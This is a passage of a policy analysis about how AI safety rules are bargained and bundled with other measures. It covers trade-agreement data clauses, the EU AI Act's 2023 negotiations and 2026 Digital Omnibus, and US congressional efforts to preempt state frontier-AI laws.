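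Packages can also fail when negotiators leave out someone whose consent they need. Teasdale (2012), in *The Penguin Companion to European Union*, describes a deal among EU governments in June 2008. Britain stopped blocking a revised law on working time and accepted one on agency workers, in return for concessions on both. The European Parliament had not been part of the deal and rejected the concessions to Britain. The revised working-time law never passed.

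### AI clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements already contain clauses that affect AI. In *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, Khorana and Mahate (2026) examined 16 of these agreements, covering 50 countries. They scored each clause on how prominent it is and how strongly it commits governments. The clauses they call AI provisions are mostly rules about data. None of the five subjects they coded covers testing a model, auditing its developer or reporting an incident.

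| Subject | Agreements with a clause | Clauses coded as binding | What a binding clause requires of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows across borders | 16 | 10 | Let companies transfer data abroad |
| Data privacy | 12 | 9 | Maintain laws that protect personal data |
| Location of computing | 7 | 7 | Don't force companies to use computing facilities in the country |
| Open government data | 4 | 4 | Make government data available |
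| National data infrastructure | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

Khorana and Mahate code 30 of the 40 clauses as binding. One of the 30 is doubtful. The open-data clause in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, says only that members "shall endeavour" to publish data, and that phrase ranks below an obligation on the study's own scale.

Seventeen of the 30 binding clauses restrict governments by forbidding barriers to data transfers or rules on where computing takes place. Only the nine privacy clauses require governments to protect people from misuse of data. A country that required a powerful model to run on local servers, so that its inspectors could reach them, might have to justify the requirement under an exception in its trade agreements.

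The exceptions determine how much these clauses restrict governments. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement, has binding language on data transfers and computing facilities, but its footnotes let each government decide for itself whether a restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada leaves governments much less room to impose such restrictions.

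Another clause in that agreement, outside the study's five subjects, could matter more for safety. It bars members from demanding access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still require code for a specific investigation or inspection. A law that made every developer hand over code before release would fit that exception less easily.

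The clause closest to a safety rule, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement's article on AI, is much weaker. In it, members promise only to "endeavour" to promote ethical governance frameworks. Trade negotiators have therefore tended to set firm limits on regulation but only encourage safety. Khorana and Mahate suggest that the limits are firm because governments make stronger commitments on data that private firms trade in than on public data or infrastructure.

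The researchers also warn that trade templates may constrain national AI rules that are still developing. Governments that negotiate many agreements tend to reuse their earlier texts, and latecomers may have little power to change them. The study doesn't test whether any clause has stopped a government from regulating AI. Its labels are also somewhat circular, because it defines "rule-makers" as the countries with the highest and fastest-growing scores. A country could join that group by signing many strong agreements that others drafted.

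### What should carry over to AI safety rules

As in earlier agreements, linking an AI safety rule to another measure should help only if the reluctant party values that measure. Trade offers helped alliance talks only once governments wanted trade agreements, and the mining rules in the Law of the Sea failed when the countries that disliked them could do without the package. An AI developer that doesn't need a government's contracts, permits or market has little reason to accept a safety duty in exchange for them.

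The warning about selection should apply to AI rules too. If the companies that accept a testing rule already test their models, full compliance will be weak evidence that the rule changed their behavior. Researchers would need to know what the companies did before the rule applied, and which companies or countries avoided it. The problem is worse for voluntary commitments, since anyone who finds them burdensome can decline.

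Egypt could negotiate a trade agreement without a human rights clause, but a company can't decline a national law unless it leaves the market or gets an exemption. A legislature can also fine a company directly. Hafner-Burton's case for tying duties to trade benefits therefore applies mainly to agreements between governments, which usually can't fine one another.

The forest results are a poor guide to most frontier safety rules. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what a developer is training there or whether it reported its test results honestly. A clause limiting data centre construction might work as the forest clauses did. Inspectors would need access to check compliance with rules on testing or model behaviour, and the company or its government could refuse it.

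Poast's finding that linkage raised the chance of a military alliance before 1945 by 23 or 36 points is no basis for estimating its effect on an AI safety clause in a bill or a trade agreement. The climate experiment is similarly limited because it tested particular American policies in 2020. Frontier safety might gain less from being bundled with a minimum wage, or more from being bundled with a policy the experiment didn't include.

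Time is probably the biggest difference between the seabed rules and AI safety rules. Governments took twelve years to repair the seabed rules, and the delay did little harm because commercial mining had not begun. AI developers release new frontier models every few months. A package that postpones a safety rule for twelve years, or even for the 7.2 years that Spector's multi-issue treaties took, would leave many generations of models not covered by the rule.

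## How the EU's competitiveness agenda changed the AI Act

European governments and companies have twice cited competitiveness as a reason to change the AI Act, first in 2023, while negotiators were still writing it, and again after it became law in 2024. Both times, critics feared that safety rules would disappear. Most of the rules survived, but some now cover fewer systems and others start later, which can permanently exempt some systems.

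### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Its text covered every "foundation model", as people then called general-purpose models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the model, document it and register it in an EU database. Parliament made no exception for small models or open-source ones, which anyone can download and adapt.

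By the autumn, negotiators were making progress on a tiered approach with stricter duties for more powerful models (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Then France, Germany and Italy, under pressure from AI companies at home, opposed binding rules for the models themselves. The best known of these companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were trying to catch up with much larger American rivals.

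According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They argued that the risks come from the uses of AI, not the technology itself, and proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies. Under the proposal, authorities could impose penalties only after repeated breaches. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reports that the governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did.

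The three governments were in a strong position because they needed only one more country to block the law in the Council. A blocking minority must include at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy have almost half between them. Parliament could also refuse a deal, but it would then have lost the bans and the high-risk rules as well, and an election was due the following June. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that leaving out foundation models could make the whole Act a failure.

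The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with binding duties | All foundation models | None, unless the developer signs the code | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk |
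| Testing and risk reduction | Every model | Data sheets with the results of bias studies | Only models that pose systemic risk |
| Size threshold | None | None | Above 10²⁵ training operations, the law presumes systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Same duties as other models | No binding duties to be exempt from | Exempt from most documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Penalties | Fines | Only after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

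The threshold counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the limit. A developer above the limit can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

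When negotiators agreed on this threshold, it probably covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models, all American. Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models were well below it. The objecting governments thus protected their own companies from the most expensive duties but failed to keep those duties out of the law. Negotiators were already discussing tiers before the three governments objected, so the objections can't fully explain the tiers. The governments' pressure more plausibly explains why the duties below the threshold are so light.

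Parliament lost mandatory testing for most models and most of the documentation requirements for open-source ones. Still, the Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of the model duties that remained. The competitiveness argument narrowed a rule that Parliament had only just proposed, even though the same text contained no separate industrial policy.

### From the Draghi report to a pause

Mario Draghi published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service, he argued that accumulated regulation raises costs and keeps companies out of markets, and asked the EU to simplify its laws with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. The Commission took up this request in its 2025 work programme, which announced a series of omnibus proposals.

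In the same programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have helped people suing over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. That may well have been true, since the proposal had made little progress in two years, but the timing suggests that the new agenda contributed.

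A revised directive on product liability fills part of the gap. It covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help someone whom an AI system had unfairly rejected for a job, whereas the withdrawn directive might have.

The liability directive was the clearest removal in either episode. It was easy to remove because it was still a proposal, which the Commission could withdraw. The AI Act was already law, so weakening it required majorities in both Parliament and the Council.

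Pressure to pause the Act grew during 2025. In July a group of large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay of both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, and the model duties took effect on schedule in August. In September Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and on 19 November the Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

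### The Commission's case and its critics

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product rules by following technical standards, but the standards for the AI Act were late. Some governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules, or the bodies that would check products before sale. In its proposal, the European Commission argued that these gaps could raise compliance costs significantly and slow innovation. A developer might have had to pay once to follow its own reading of the law, and again to meet the standard when it came out.

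The Commission therefore wanted the duties to begin after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, six months later for systems such as hiring software and twelve months later for AI in products. If it never confirmed this, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

Other parts of the proposal had little to do with late standards. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and providers that judged their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to register them. The Commission expected the proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending the duty on staff AI literacy, and between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable.

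The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council soon found several. For instance, they chose fixed dates over flexible ones and a shorter registration form over no registration.

Critics objected both to the delay and to the other changes proposed with it. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, thought the proposals went far beyond the "targeted modification" that the Commission had described. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing implementation problems, but opposed the changes to registration and AI literacy. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". But Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in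 Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timetable reasonable.

Small firms were among the intended beneficiaries, but according to the Parliament briefing, those that answered the Commission's call for evidence mostly wanted more guidance, support tools and simpler compliance, not legal changes. Business associations asked for new dates, while charities and individual citizens disputed the need for them.

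### What each institution wanted

*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) sets out the main differences between the Commission, the Council and Parliament's committees, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard compares their positions clause by clause. The final wording comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). The last column compares the outcome with the AI Act of 2024.

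| Provision | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | After tools are ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | Same dates as the Council | Same dates | Postponed |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies | AI Act applies, with more guidance | Lighter duties for AI in products under sectoral safety laws | Machinery law applies instead, with matching AI requirements due by August 2028 | Removed from the AI Act, replacement pending |
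| Marking AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Postponed |
| Registration of systems that providers judge exempt | End it | Keep a simpler version | Keep a simpler version | Simpler version | Kept |
| AI literacy of staff | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Same as the Commission | Companies must support it | Companies must take measures to support it | Narrowed |
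| AI Office powers | Sole supervisor of more AI systems | Same, with exceptions for national authorities | Same aim, different rules for working with national authorities | Sole supervisor, with exceptions and detailed powers | Added |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | More companies may use it | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary | More companies may use it, where strictly necessary | Data protection limit narrowed |
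| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No ban | Ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Added |

The Commission had called the registration duty a disproportionate burden. In the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), which shows deletions and additions, the member governments replaced that passage with a statement that registration was crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They then shortened the registration form. Civil society groups had asked in February for the duty to be restored, although the drafts don't show whether the governments were responding to them.

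Governments can also cite competitiveness to defend a safety rule, as Estonia did with AI literacy. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member governments' written comments, Estonia objected to moving the AI literacy duty from companies to governments. It argued that the "development of AI literacy is necessary for competitiveness" and suggested that governments support companies instead. The Council kept the Commission's version, but Parliament wanted a duty on companies, and a softened form of that duty is now law. Keeping a duty on companies must reduce the €222.75 million saving, though nobody has published a new figure.

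Developers may need sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, to discover whether a system treats some groups worse than others, but collecting it creates a privacy risk. The 2024 Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose. The omnibus extends that permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, on condition that no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. Privacy advocates can see this as a loss and anti-discrimination advocates as a gain, so the change is hard to classify as weakening or strengthening the rules.

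The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained power. It became the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and banking. The Commission had planned to define the office's powers later, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law, including the power to enter business premises, demand access to AI systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Dealing with one regulator is often cheaper for a large company than dealing with 27, so the change served both simplification and enforcement. Whether it works will depend on staffing. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time posts, of which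 it could fill only 15 by moving people from other work.

### The failed round in April

Parliament and the Council had both accepted the delay, to December 2027 and August 2028, before they began negotiating with each other. When a 12-hour session collapsed on 28 April 2026, they were arguing mainly about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

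Parliament wanted more deregulation than the Council did, although it is often the stricter institution on digital rights. It had voted for lighter AI Act duties on products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys, while the Council had asked only for guidance on how the laws fit together. In March, a group of business organisations had asked for something similar to Parliament's position, warning that companies would face overlapping and possibly conflicting obligations.

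On 7 May negotiators agreed to exempt only machinery. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* notes that they considered exempting medical devices and toys but decided against it. Those products may still get some relief, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be set aside where a product law already protects people equally well. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk.

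The changes the Commission listed in November included neither the machinery exemption nor the new definition. The negotiators then loosened the Act for industrial AI more than the Commission had suggested. Linklaters, a law firm, describes the final deal as a watered-down version of a modest proposal, which is fair for the clauses on registration and literacy but not for those on industrial AI.

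The outcome for machinery is also the hardest to judge, because the Commission has yet to write the matching requirements. These must cover areas such as risk management, data and human oversight, and keep the level of protection consistent. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) takes these safeguards as a sign that negotiators did not intend to deregulate industrial AI completely. If the Commission writes equivalent rules on time, machine makers will follow one law instead of two, and workers will lose little protection. If it misses the deadline, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer be available as a fallback.

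In the bargaining model, a clause does better when its supporters have a good alternative to a deal. Without a deal, the existing law would have applied, and most high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 with no standards in place. Industry had more to fear from that date than the Act's defenders did, which may be why industry accepted an exemption for machinery alone. This reasoning doesn't explain why the registration duty returned, because the governments had restored it before they began bargaining with Parliament.

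Parliament approved its opening position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament passed the final law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Many members apparently disliked the law but did not want to defeat it with the August deadline weeks away.

### Why a competitiveness package gained a ban

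The Commission's proposal did not address sexual deepfakes. Spain suggested a ban in early 2026, after scandals in which AI products generated sexual images of real people, some of them children. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the idea in their written comments. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because they could delay the law and leave companies uncertain about what would apply in August. Belgium also worried about delay, even though it supported the ban.

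The omnibus helped mainly because legislators could add the ban to a law that had to pass by the summer, like a must-pass bill in the United States. A separate amendment to the AI Act could have taken years.

The two institutions probably did not trade the ban for the delay, because both had included a ban in their opening positions, although they disagreed about its details. Political groups inside Parliament could still have made such a trade, with the ban offered to members who disliked the delay. After the final vote, Parliament's two lead negotiators emphasised different parts of the package, and each could present it to supporters as a success. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, speaking first of "pressing the pause button", and the liberal Michael McNamara saying he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban".

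The ban extends beyond a few disreputable apps to any system that can predictably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. These measures might include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, or filtering its output. The provider must also respond when users find ways around them. General image generators must meet this duty from December 2026, a year before the first high-risk rules begin. In effect, legislators used a competitiveness package to pass a binding safeguard for generative AI, though for only one kind of harm.

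### Why the systemic-risk duties stayed the same

The companies that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 also wanted to pause the duties on general-purpose models, but the omnibus left those duties almost unchanged. Developers of the most capable models must still evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the new law did not suspend or defer obligations that already applied.

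Timing is probably the main reason the model duties survived. They had been in force since August 2025, and the Commission had published a code of practice that developers could use to comply with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed it. The argument that standards and authorities were missing did not apply to these duties, because the code was ready and the AI Office was already their supervisor.

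The 2023 compromise may also have protected the duties. The costly ones apply only above the compute threshold, so few European companies have to meet them. Manufacturers of machines and medical devices, who lobbied hardest on the high-risk rules, had no reason to lobby on frontier model testing. Reopening the subject could also have revived the 2023 dispute. Parliament's research service warned that simplification might upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations.

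If this explanation is right, narrowing a rule can help it survive later. The three governments' campaign in 2023 left fewer companies under the strictest duties, and so fewer that wanted those duties removed. This protection could weaken if many European developers cross the threshold, because they may ask for the relief that Mistral sought in 2025.

The omnibus ended the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice, but the Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its conclusion.

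### Late standards, Washington and lobbyists

There are at least three possible explanations for the omnibus besides the competitiveness agenda. The most convincing of these is the delay in producing technical standards, which governments, small-business groups and law firms all treated as a problem. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that difficulties with standards helped drive the extension.

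But late standards cannot explain the whole package. The duty on AI literacy had applied since February 2025 and needed no standard. Late standards also don't explain why AI in machinery moved to a different law. The AI Act already allowed the Commission to write its own common specifications if standards came late, so delay was not the only option.

The switch to fixed dates is further evidence of this. Under the Commission's proposal, if it had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, hiring software would have had to comply from June 2027. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the deadline at the proposal's latest possible date, 2 December 2027, however early the standards arrive. They had a reasonable motive, since Ireland, Denmark and others thought that companies needed certainty, but that motive concerns the convenience of business rather than missing tools.

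American pressure is a weaker explanation for the law's contents. The Trump administration had attacked EU digital rules and threatened tariffs over them, which may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act. But a law meant to satisfy Washington would probably have eased the rules for large American developers and platforms. The law instead kept their duties for AI models, gave the AI Office new powers over the systems they build, and created a new obligation for image generators by banning sexual deepfakes. The biggest exemption went to machinery, an industry in which Europe is strong.

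Lobbyists got some of what they wanted. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law uses those dates. It had also asked for a one-year grace period for marking AI output, but existing systems got only four months. Telecom companies supported ending the registration duty, but the duty stayed. They had also wanted the high-risk rules to wait until a year after the standards were in place. Product manufacturers wanted sectoral laws to govern AI in every regulated industry, but got this only for machinery.

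Industry getting what it asked for doesn't prove that it had influence, especially since the dates adopted were the latest ones the Commission itself had proposed. The mixed record suggests that industry did best when it asked for more time and when governments already had a practical reason to agree. It seems to have done worse when it asked to drop a duty that required little work, such as filling in a registration form.

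Bundling in the strict sense explains little of this. Legislators dealt with the AI amendments separately from the rest of the digital package so that they could finish before August, which made it harder to trade an AI clause for a data clause. The competitiveness agenda mattered more because it gave the Commission a reason to reopen the Act and a chance to write the first draft of the amendments. Parliament and the Council then argued about how to delay the high-risk duties, and neither proposed keeping the original date.

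### When a delay becomes an exemption

Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by sixteen months for most systems and by twelve for AI in products. Part of the effect is permanent, because the duties apply to systems already on the market when they begin only if their design later changes significantly. The later start date extends this exemption to systems released during the delay.

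Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in October 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day. Under the omnibus, the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without ever meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The omnibus also clarifies that one sale before the cut-off covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

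The number of systems that escape this way depends on what counts as a significant change and how often companies make one. A chatbot that screens job applicants may get a new underlying model every few months and quickly lose its exemption, while a bank's credit-scoring system could run for years with few changes. Companies also have a new reason to launch products before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even when a redesign would make them safer.

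The start dates for the high-risk duties could move again. The Commission is reviewing the combined effect of all EU digital laws, which it calls the second step of its simplification programme. It cannot postpone the duties by itself, because Parliament and the Council refused to give it any control over the timetable. If the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, legislators will have to pass another amendment before 2 December or let the duties begin without the standards.

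## Whether large US bills carry safety rules or remove them

Unlike the EU, which was amending its own AI law, the United States has no comparable federal law. Much of the fight in Congress has been over whether to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried to pass it in one bill after another, and they have had to offer more after each failure.

| Date | Vehicle | State laws affected | Offered in return | Status in December 2026 |
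|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Almost all AI-specific laws, for ten years | No federal safety rule | Passed the House, then rewritten in the Senate |
| June 2025 | Senate budget bill | AI laws in states that took new federal money | A share of $500 million, then a shorter ban with exemptions | Struck, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Defence bill | No agreed text | No agreed text | Left out |
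| December 2025 | Executive order | None directly, but lawsuits and funding conditions | Nothing | State frontier laws still stand |
| June 2026 | White House package | State AI laws, for three years | Laws on child safety, likeness and age verification | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits of frontier developers | Frontier part split off in July |
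| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier-safety laws | Audits and emergency orders | Revised in November |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block models | Not enacted |
| November–December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | No stronger state laws | No preemption to pay for | Proposed |

### The ban in the budget bill

The House put the first version of a ban on state AI laws in its 2025 tax and spending bill. For ten years, states could not have enforced laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except general laws and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill contained no rules to replace the blocked state laws. The House passed it by 215 votes to 214. In June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted yes, said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no because of it. Had she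 objected before the vote, she could have forced party leaders to choose between the clause and the bill.

The Senate's Byrd rule required the clause to have a connection to federal money. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, offered $500 million to states that paused their AI laws, on top of an existing broadband programme of about $42 billion. Spread evenly, the new money came to $10 million a state, a small sum for giving up ten years of legislative power. Critics thought the wording also put the older grants at risk, and a state's average share of those was about 85 times as large. If they were right, the clause threatened states with losing far more than it offered them. The parliamentarian let a version of it stay in the bill.

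The money did not address the concerns of the senators whose votes Cruz needed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about children and about musicians, whose voices her state protects from AI imitation. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions for laws on both subjects. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could have challenged a child-safety law on that ground. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, saying Congress should first pass its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

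The Senate struck the preemption clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz voted to strike the clause once the deal had collapsed. Still, the outcome fits the prediction that clauses without a majority of their own fail more often where members can remove them individually. Preemption passed the House in a package that members had to accept or reject as a whole, but failed in the Senate, where members can force votes on amendments to a budget bill. The clause would have cancelled safety rules, so in this case the chance to remove it protected them.

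### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the yearly defence bill, and President Trump supported the idea. The leaders never published an agreed text, so it is hard to say what they would have given in return. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they would look for another bill to put it in, and the final defence bill left preemption out.

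Sponsors of an unpopular clause have an obvious reason to attach it to a must-pass bill, but the people responsible for the bill have to get it passed. Defence bills need Democratic votes in the Senate, and several prominent Republicans also opposed preemption, so leaders had little reason to risk the defence bill by including it.

Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also revived the broadband condition, this time applying it to money left over after states had paid for their networks. Trump asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. He did not list frontier safety among these exceptions.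 Despite the order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a frontier-safety law about a week later.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed

California first tried to set safety rules for the largest AI models with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other very large harms, have a way to shut a model down, and get an outside audit each year. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers.

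Both bills also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies, so it can't explain why one bill passed and the other failed. It was the kind of industrial benefit that supporters of a growth strategy would add to a safety rule.

The comparison is limited because it covers only two bills, and because before the second one Newsom had a report from experts he had convened, who recommended more disclosure by developers. CalCompute may also have been too small a benefit to win anyone over, since both versions left the legislature to find the money to build it. But the more likely reason for the different result is that the safety duties changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several state bills, supports this explanation. The most demanding bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror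 what companies already do became law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, followed this pattern, because Hochul obtained amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 before she signed it. Illinois went further with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

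These laws changed what safety advocates would lose from preemption. In May 2025 none of the three existed, so under the House's ban frontier-safety groups would have lost only the laws they hoped to pass. A year later SB 53 was in force, Hochul had signed RAISE, and the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315. Refusing a deal now left advocates with three laws instead of none. In the bargaining model, this raised their reservation point, so the offers should have improved.

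The state laws were only one reason the offers improved. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and according to Bullock, Trahan wrote that this motivated her to support a federal bill. Obernolte had been searching for months for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Democrat could have asked for safety rules in return even without any state laws. The influence of the state laws is easier to see in the draft's wording. Bullock says some of its transparency clauses come almost word for word from SB 53.

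### Two offers in June 2026

In June 2026, supporters of preemption made separate offers to two groups. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in which the administration wanted to block state AI laws for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies. Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

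This was close to what Blackburn had asked for when she abandoned the 2025 compromise. It was a real concession to a senator whose withdrawal had helped defeat the budget clause. But it offered frontier-safety groups nothing and drew new opposition from free-speech groups. No such exchange has become law.

The other offer was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June with two more members from each party. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that neither Obernolte nor Trahan held a leadership role on the House committee responsible for AI.

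The draft was itself a large bundle. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's subjects, which range from workforce development and AI literacy to international standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces parts of it to earlier bipartisan bills, including one to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

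The draft's frontier safety rules went much further than SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits. They would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by CAISI, to judge continuously whether their precautions were good enough. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says that CAISI's authorised funding would have grown from $15 million to $100 million a year, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the new duties.

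The draft's cybersecurity part would have extended until fiscal 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal. Including the renewal in the AI draft gave it another chance to pass and gave legislators who cared about it a reason to back the rest. The link between cybersecurity and AI was at least partly substantive, since concern about AI cyberattacks had brought Trahan into the negotiations.

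These two offers look a little like the auction in the three-bloc example, but there was no single seller. The White House was courting child-safety supporters and artists, while Obernolte was bargaining with Trahan. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. There is also no sign that competition weakened the frontier clauses, several of which became stronger in July.

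### Who would have paid for the June draft

The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, but it was unclear which laws this covered. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the frontier laws in New York and Illinois would survive. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, along with California's. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper thought the language could override all three states' laws.

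The draft also affected laws outside frontier safety. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would end a California law requiring developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. It would also have replaced part of another California law, on marking AI-generated images, audio and video, with voluntary federal standards. Laws on the use of AI and general laws on civil rights and consumer privacy would have survived. But Bullock warned that no existing statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent for its meaning.

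Sacha Haworth, director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That is wrong about the bill as a whole, which offered audits that no federal law requires. Her claim is easier to defend from her allies' point of view, because the audits would have addressed the concerns of people worried about catastrophes, while those worried about training data or watermarks would have lost some protections.

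Bullock suggested what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would cancel state rules on catastrophic risk only where it created federal ones on the same subject. He expected most of the AI safety community and other opponents of the draft, such as child-safety advocates, to support such a bill or stay neutral. It would still be a trade, but no group would gain federal rules by giving up state laws that matter to another group.

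### From 269 pages to one subject

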